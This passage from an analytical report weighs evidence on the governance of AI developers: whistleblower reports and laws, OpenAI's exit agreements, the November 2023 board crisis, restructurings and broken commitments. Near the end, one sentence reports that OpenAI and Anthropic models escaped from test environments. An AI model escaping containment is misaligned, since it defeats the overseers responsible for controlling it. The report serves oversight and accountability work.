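Research on banks gives some support for watching the people who control risk, but it mostly concerns their standing in the company rather than their departures. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies. Four of its parts describe the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other parts cover the board's risk committee, including how often it meets.

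Companies that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. Because the score was measured first, it is less likely that losses caused the weak scores. But a cautious company may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so giving the officer a raise would not necessarily make a reckless company safer.

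The index doesn't count resignations. A risk officer's exit would lower the score only if the company left the post empty or gave the successor less rank or pay. By analogy, an overseer of AI developers should care more about what happened to the post than about who left. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, for example, its head of safety systems has reported to an executive who is also responsible for research progress. This could weaken safety staff when safety and research progress conflict, or it could involve them earlier in building a model, and the new reporting line alone doesn't show which.

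### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can compile a list of staff who have left from public posts, news reports, professional profiles and the author lists of papers. The list will over-represent senior and outspoken people and miss many who leave quietly. It also includes little about new hires, so a team that replaced everyone who left may appear to be shrinking.

The developer has most of the information needed to make the list useful: the size of each safety team over time, how many people joined and left, the same figures for other departments, and the dates on which staff could sell shares. It also has records that bear on why people left, such as exit interviews and written objections to a release. Its internal rules should show who can delay a launch, and its personnel files should show how long that post has been vacant.

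Even complete figures would need an agreed definition of safety work. One developer might include staff who remove abusive content, while another counts only researchers who study loss of control over advanced models. The first could report a large, stable safety team even after losing all its researchers who study loss of control.

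## Whistleblower reports and employee warnings

An overseer can learn what went wrong inside a company from an employee's report if it contains something someone else can check, but rarely from a resignation. Reports take several forms, which reach different people and prove different things.

| Form | Who receives it | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | A manager, the board or a company hotline | That the company knew of a concern by a certain date | Outsiders seldom learn that it exists |
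| Protected disclosure | An authority or other recipient named in law | Whatever its documents show, and an authority may be able to demand more | The authority may say nothing about it for years |
| Leak to the press | A journalist | Whatever the leaked document shows, if it is genuine | The leaker chooses what to pass on |
| Open letter | The public | That the signatories hold a view | It usually contains few facts that anyone can test |

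A disclosure is protected when the law forbids the employer to punish the person who makes it.

A report's value as evidence also depends on how specific it is. If an employee claims that her company released a model before its testers had finished, an overseer can compare the release date with the test logs, but the logs can't settle a claim that the company is reckless. Nor can they settle a forecast. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Critics of such warnings object that nobody can verify or disprove them, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Irving may still be right, but an overseer could not base a finding about a particular company on his estimate.

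### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between giving up their equity and signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to a passage from Vox in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk.

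In its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees with vested units, a stake they had already earned, to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Those who signed promised to keep the terms secret and not to make derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also gave up existing legal claims against the company, including whistleblowing claims. If OpenAI later established a breach, it could take the equity back.

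Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Vox then obtained documents that contained such provisions and reportedly had his signature. A signature is good evidence that he approved the documents, but weaker evidence that he had read the provision. Gizmodo also reports that some employees had only a week to decide.

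On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It made an exception for agreements that bound both sides, NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees.

The disclosure of OpenAI's exit agreement is probably the best documented about any AI developer, because anyone can read the clauses. The agreement is direct evidence of how OpenAI's management treated possible critics, though it doesn't show whether the company's models were dangerous. It also makes former employees' earlier silence harder to interpret, since they might have been satisfied or might have been protecting their equity. The public learned of the agreement only through a leak, whereas a bank examiner could have asked for a bank's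 standard exit agreement on the first day of an examination.

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements against criticism of risks, and no threats to a critic's vested equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
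- a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Of the 13 signatories, 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they feared consequences but doesn't show that the fear was justified.

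Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. The one specific allegation it found was Kokotajlo's statement to the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but the Times later reported that the company had reversed itself and confirmed a test in India that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed beforehand. The allegation was secondhand, but it was specific enough about the product and the missed step for Microsoft to investigate. Platformer also noted that the exit agreements might explain why the letter gave so little detail.

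The next disclosure was a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law and forbids companies to obstruct people from reporting possible violations to it. "One or more" anonymous whistleblowers filed the complaint and followed it with a letter dated 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, stated as fact that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

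OpenAI's exit release supports only part of the complaint. It made departing employees waive any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which an employee could have read as including SEC whistleblower awards. But the same clause expressly allowed them to give information to any state or federal agency. The complaint also concerned other OpenAI agreements, so the release doesn't refute it.

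Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions (Grassley 2024). He also asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had agreed. The SEC does not normally say whether it is investigating a company, so outsiders can't judge what the complaint achieved unless the agency brings a case.

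### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration saying Altman "was a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit practices. An overseer could not test the judgment of Altman's integrity against a record, but could compare the claim about his knowledge with the documents he signed and what he told staff.

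Two later disputes involve employees who lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company for retaliation. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety mechanisms and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately comment.

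A court can test much of Kim's account, because calendars, messages and a draft presentation would show what he raised and when. His lawyers also had to base his case on existing law, so they argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He would probably have had less protection if they had argued only that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was dangerous.

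In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter. That many signatures is good evidence that concern is common in the industry, but weak evidence about any one employer. The text had to be general enough for staff of competing companies to endorse, and the total depends on how many people each company employs and how safe they feel signing. If 300 of 6,000 employees signed at one company and 60 of 400 at another, the smaller company would have three times the rate (15 percent against 5). This could be because its staff are more worried or because its managers are more tolerant of dissent. An overseer would need the signatures broken down by employer and job, and would still have to ask the signatories what they had seen.

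The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 had warned inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand or control. After a September news article, OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The three deny being the source of the leak.

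OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Jasmine Wang, one of the fired researchers, worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is a prediction, but outside audits do have a real weakness here because they depend on what staff are willing to tell the auditors.

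Anthropic gave a clearer instruction when it granted outside evaluators at METR nearly the same access as an employee. It said its employees should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture. A written rule like this protects secrets and tells employees in advance what they may say. But it also prevents the auditor from learning about the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers.

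Anthropic was also embarrassed that autumn, when a draft federal AI bill it had been circulating privately became public. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the draft would have made it very hard for government to stop dangerous AI development. The draft also listed a state's power to halt a model among the powers to be removed, but Wiblin noticed that this clause was not connected to the part of the bill that would remove them. Readers could not have discovered this from rumours about the bill alone. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws.

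### Whom the law protects

The table sets out the three legal regimes that matter most for employees of American AI developers: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the EU's whistleblower directive as it applies to the AI Act, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 and which is still a bill.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
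| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | A breach of the AI Act | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
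| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the issue | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or someone at the company with power to act |
| What the recipient must do | A large developer must run an anonymous channel, update the reporter monthly and brief its directors quarterly | A national authority must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases | The Labor Department would handle complaints of retaliation |

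SB 53 protects only a narrow group of whistleblowers. Jacob Coxon trained models at Anthropic, so he would probably not have been protected if he had reported a danger there. The danger must also pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Other California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report a breach of law.

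Once an employee who does qualify shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one in January 2026, where the employer gives a reason for the dismissal unrelated to safety. Kim can't rely on it, because xAI dismissed him before the law took effect.

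SB 53 does not list private auditors among the recipients of protected reports. It would therefore not protect an employee for telling METR about a hidden danger, although reporting the same facts to the attorney general could qualify. This gap will matter more as developers invite in outside evaluators.

The EU's AI Office opened its online reporting tool in November 2025. A person can report in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Many safety concerns should count as possible breaches of the AI Act, because the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against dismissal by an American employer.

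In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the US bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which also describes the September attempt. The bill would cover more people than SB 53 and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger, even if no law had been broken. That protection addresses the main complaint in the 2024 open letter.

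Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the proposal displaced SB 53's employee protections along with its safety duties, and Congress had not passed Grassley's bill, many staff could lose their most specific legal protection.

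These laws do more to protect whistleblowers than to make anyone investigate the dangers they report. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to act on a disclosure. A bank's supervisor, by comparison, can send examiners to look at the bank's records.

Little is public about how often AI employees use these channels. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information on the reports received.

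### What a count of reports can mean

Those figures will be hard to interpret because the number of reports depends on both how many problems staff notice and how willing they are to report them. The companies in the table are imaginary.

| Company | Problems staff notice | Share they report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run, open | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Badly run, fairly closed | 40 | 20% | 8 |
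| Badly run, fearful | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Very well run, fairly open | 4 | 50% | 2 |

An overseer who saw only the last column would rate a careful company and a careless one the same. Ranking companies by how few reports they had would be worse, because it would reward a company whose staff were afraid to report. Grassley's question about requests to speak to federal authorities has the same problem. An answer of zero might have meant that staff had nothing to disclose, or that nobody dared to ask.

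A few people can also account for a large share of whistleblower reports. Two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips the SEC received in its 2024 fiscal year, according to its annual report.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that a high number of internal reports is more often a good sign than a bad one. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports made by employees of American public companies through internal hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, they linked a one-standard-deviation increase in use to 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years. A hotline lets managers fix a problem before it reaches a court. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so the study doesn't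 prove that more reports would help a badly run one. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace matters, with which managers have far more experience than with AI risk.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had uncovered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

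The study also shows why a lack of employee reports is weak evidence of safety. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person claimed they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money made a large difference, with employees uncovering 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, against 14 percent in other industries. None of the three AI regimes in the table above pays such a reward.

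These results may not fully apply to AI. Fraud breaks existing law and usually leaves false entries in a company's accounts, while an employee worried about a model may have only a technical judgment that colleagues dispute. The sample also contains only frauds that someone exposed, so it can't show how many employees saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, or how many made accusations that proved false.

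An overseer could learn more from where staff send reports and whether the same problems recur than from the number of reports. If external complaints rise while internal ones stay rare, staff may have stopped trusting the company's own channel. Several internal reports about the same unfinished test, months apart, suggest that managers are not addressing the problem, much as a repeated audit finding would at a bank.

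### False and self-interested reports

Some employees have reasons to exaggerate. Markov worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, when he made his declaration. Kim wants damages, and by the time he sued he had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Kokotajlo had a reason to stay quiet, because speaking could have cost him a fortune, so he was probably sincere. Sincere people can still be mistaken, so motive mainly helps in deciding how much checking a claim needs.

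A second report corroborates the first only if the two sources are independent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company skipped a required test, and that an employee is three times as likely to report a skipped test if the report is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 43 percent. A second report of the same quality, from someone who saw the test records separately, raises it to about 69 percent. If the second person only heard the story from the first, the chance should stay near 43 percent.

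Public accounts of AI companies make it easy to mistake one person's claim for several independent reports. Two watchdog groups published the "OpenAI Files" in June 2025, drawing on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts (Nolan, 2025). Such a collection helps an overseer find evidence, but a claim that appears in a news story, a court brief and the collection may still come from one person.

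Documents from the time are usually better evidence than later recollections, especially if the employee wrote them before any quarrel with the employer. An email objecting to a launch date can't have been revenge for a dismissal three months later, even if it was wrong about the risk. Companies hold most of these records, so a company with a sound reason for a dismissal can often support it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its October dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". OpenAI could let an independent reviewer test that claim, without publishing the secret, by sharing the policy and the messages that allegedly breached it. The disappearing messages are a problem for both sides because they may have shown whether there was a leak.

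## Board crises and changes in who controls the company

A board of directors can demand records, question executives and dismiss the chief executive, while an employee who thinks the company is mishandling a danger can usually do little more than report it. A public dispute between a board and its executives may therefore show outsiders what directors with unusual access thought of the company's leaders.

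### What counts as a board crisis

A board crisis is a breakdown in relations between a board and the executives it oversees, in which at least one side has taken a step outsiders can see, such as a dismissal, a public accusation or a mass resignation.

Ordinary turnover on a board isn't a crisis. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards in July 2026, but there was no dispute. A planned restructuring, in which a company uses a legal process to change who appoints its directors, isn't a crisis either, although a crisis can lead to one. A founder who holds most of the votes can also lawfully replace directors without a crisis, since they serve only as long as the founder wants them.

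### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Three of the six directors worked there: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive. The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), but the board gave no examples. Brockman quit that day, as did three other staff, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, which had invested billions of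 dollars and supplied computing power, said it remained committed to Murati and her team, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back, and Murati championed the effort. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

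By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

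OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The law firm's review and the former directors' account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024 but kept the full report private. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without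 a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concerns behind the dismissal.

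These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors could lose trust in a chief executive because he inaccurately described a safety check, without believing that the product was dangerous. WilmerHale could accurately describe that as a breakdown of trust, and Toner as a failure of safety oversight.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves by betraying the nonprofit's mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, several people had to describe the crisis under oath.

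McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described complaints from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati said her concern was "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that Altman had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is more persuasive because she worked for Altman's return in 2023, though she has since founded a competing company.

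Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo only to the independent directors, and said that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He also said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are not fully independent evidence against Altman.

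Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one, an allegation specific enough to check. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, as expert witnesses often do, so his opinion isn't evidence for it.

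Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the directors' handling of Altman's dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he couldn't get a straight answer from them and had feared employees would leave en masse, California Insider reported. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Whether or not he did, Microsoft's offer of jobs put heavy pressure on the board.

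On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about time limits (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026), and the deadlines fell in 2021 and 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle anything about the events of November 2023. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested he would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence (Fortune, 2026).

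### Failed oversight, overruled oversight or an incompetent board

People who accept the same basic facts still disagree about what the crisis showed. Different evidence would support each interpretation.

| Interpretation | What would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight had already failed | Minutes showing that directors received late or false information for years and rarely checked it | Toner and McCauley say they could not rely on what Altman told them |
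| Oversight worked, and others overruled it | Original messages that confirm the main allegations, and a record of milder remedies that the board had tried | Murati and Sutskever support some of the allegations, and staff and Microsoft had the means to make the dismissal unworkable |
| The board was incompetent | Allegations that fall apart when someone checks them, or no plan for explaining the decision | WilmerHale found no full inquiry, Shear had to demand evidence, and Nadella got no clear explanation |

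The directors probably had substantial reasons to distrust Altman, since people who later disagreed about whether he should return described similar conduct, but they handled the dismissal badly. Their judgment could still have been correct even if they could not defend it. The employees' letter shows how much support Altman had, but not whether he had been honest with the board.

It is hardest to establish whether a competent board would have won. Directors with verified evidence, a willing successor and an explanation ready for staff on the first day might have kept enough people to run the company. But employees would still have risked losing a share sale, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs. If even a well-prepared board would have lost, OpenAI's directors never had in practice the power that the company's legal documents gave them.

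WilmerHale's full report, the board's minutes for the year before the dismissal, and the files on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review would settle much of this.

### How an examiner might grade the episode

The two factors in the bank rating that apply most directly are domination by one person and oversight by the board and management. Suppose an examiner had graded OpenAI on these two alone at the end of November 2023.

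A 2 requires weaknesses to be minor, and it is hard to call a weakness minor when the company comes close to losing almost all its staff in four days. An examiner could still defend a 2 by giving most weight to the directors' vigilance. They noticed a pattern, heard complaints from senior staff, and used their main power without waiting for any harm. The replacement directors soon commissioned an outside review.

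To support a rating of 3, the examiner would point out that the board could not get information it trusted, made no adequate inquiry, had no workable succession plan and lacked the abilities that a company of this importance needed. The examiner would also cite clear evidence of domination. Altman had one of six board votes and no controlling stake, yet the company could not function without him once employees and Microsoft took his side.

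The argument for a rating of 4 depends on facts nobody has established publicly. If Altman misled colleagues about a required safety review, and the only directors willing to confront him then lost their seats, the examiner could conclude that OpenAI was mishandling significant risks and that nobody could correct it.

A rating of 3 seems best supported. The choice of interpretation has little effect on the grade, because the management rating covers the board and the executives together, and an alert board with an untrustworthy chief executive would still get a poor grade. The interpretation matters more for the remedy, because a board that failed at oversight needs better information, an overruled board needs powers it can still use under pressure, and an incompetent board needs different directors.

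### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's restructuring effort, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, persuaded OpenAI to drop that part of the plan. A year after the review began, they agreed not to oppose a revised version, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

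The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its special shares give it sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

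The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This arrangement makes the committee more independent than it was in May 2024, when OpenAI set it up with Altman as one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024).

The California memorandum also sets up oversight slightly like bank supervision. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some Foundation directors twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. But the office has no examiners inside the company and does not grade it. If the office objected to a change, it would probably have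 to go to court.

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, saw the committee's powers and the mission-only rule as "silver linings". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably one attempt to do so, but it was reversed within five days, which supports Weissman's pessimism more than it refutes it.

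Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. It chose Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, who attends company board meetings without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

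The site also alleges conflicts of interest, including a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Owning the shares doesn't prove self-dealing, so an examiner would want to know whether the three disclosed them and who negotiated and approved the contract. The Foundation also has a financial conflict, because much of its wealth is its stake in the company and it could lose billions if its committee halted an important model. It had become the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

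### Anthropic's trust and founder control

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, starting with one of five and rising over time to a majority. The trust's power over a dangerous release is indirect, because the directors it elects would have to act. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left for a government post in 2024.

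Shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. This protects the company from trustees who behave foolishly, but it also lets investors remove the trust's powers during a dispute, when they would matter most. The trust has never gone through a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell how much authority it would have in one.

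Other developers have a founder in control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. A founder with 14 percent of a company's shares on those terms would have 62 percent of the votes (1.4 / (1.4 + 0.86)), enough to choose every director in an ordinary election. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that Musk's xAI has merged with SpaceX, which he also controls.

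| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Founder-controlled developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation's board | The trust for some seats, shareholders for the rest | In practice, the founder |
| Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board | The board | Nobody, if the founder is chief executive |
| Who can change the arrangement | The Foundation, after notice to California | A large majority of shareholders | The founder, within the law |
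| Main weakness | Most directors serve on both boards | Investors can override the trust | Safety depends on one person's judgment |

Founder control has some advantages. A founder who wanted to delay a profitable model could ignore shareholders' complaints, whereas an ordinary chief executive might fear being fired. Bank examiners don't automatically mark down a bank for having a dominant owner. They check whether the owner has overruled the people who control risk and whether anyone could stop him from making a serious mistake.

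One person's control of a company is harder to defend when succession is considered, because the next controller may be someone whom no board chose for the job. Altman testified that Musk had once wanted control of OpenAI, and wanted that control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk disputes Altman's account of his motives.

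### Whether structure warns earlier than a crisis

Several of OpenAI's weaknesses existed well before November 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board that supervised him, half the directors worked for the company, and the business relied on a single large investor for computing power. An overseer could have seen from these facts that the board might struggle to remove Altman, but could not have predicted when it would try or whether it would have good reason to.

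Structure is therefore better evidence of how a company would cope with a bad decision than of whether it is making one. It also changes slowly and varies little among similar companies, so an overseer who treats every weak arrangement as a sign of imminent danger will get many false alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different structures, yet both had models escape from test environments.

Board crises are a more specific warning sign, but they are too rare to rely on, and the absence of one can be misleading. Directors at a founder-controlled company have little reason to start a fight they would lose, so the company may never have a visible crisis, however badly it manages risk. Ranking developers by how few crises they have had would therefore favour those with the weakest boards.

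Changes in structure are probably the more useful early sign, because they have dates and often require documents. An overseer could ask for an explanation when a company moves its safety committee under the chief executive, fills an independent board seat with an insider, or makes it easier for shareholders to override a trust. Any of these could happen months or years before a dispute, while the directors who might object are still on the board.

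## Broken, missed and rewritten commitments

Outsiders can check a public promise more easily than a resignation or a boardroom quarrel, because the promise has a text and usually a date. But journalists and campaigners tend to call any gap between a safety promise and later conduct a broken commitment. Even a well-run company could have some of these gaps, so an overseer judging management has to determine what kind each one is.

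### Four ways to fall short

| Event | How to recognise it | What it suggests about management |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The promise was in force and clear, and the company did something else | Executives ignored the rule, or nobody was responsible for checking it |
| Missed deadline | The date passed, but the company still accepts the promise | Poor planning or low priority, which is worse if the company stays silent or releases a model in the meantime |
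| Weakening revision | The company publishes a new text that requires less | The old rule didn't work, or it was about to become expensive |
| Disputed reading | The words allow two meanings, and the company chose the easier one | Careless drafting, or executives who decide what a rule means only when it becomes inconvenient |

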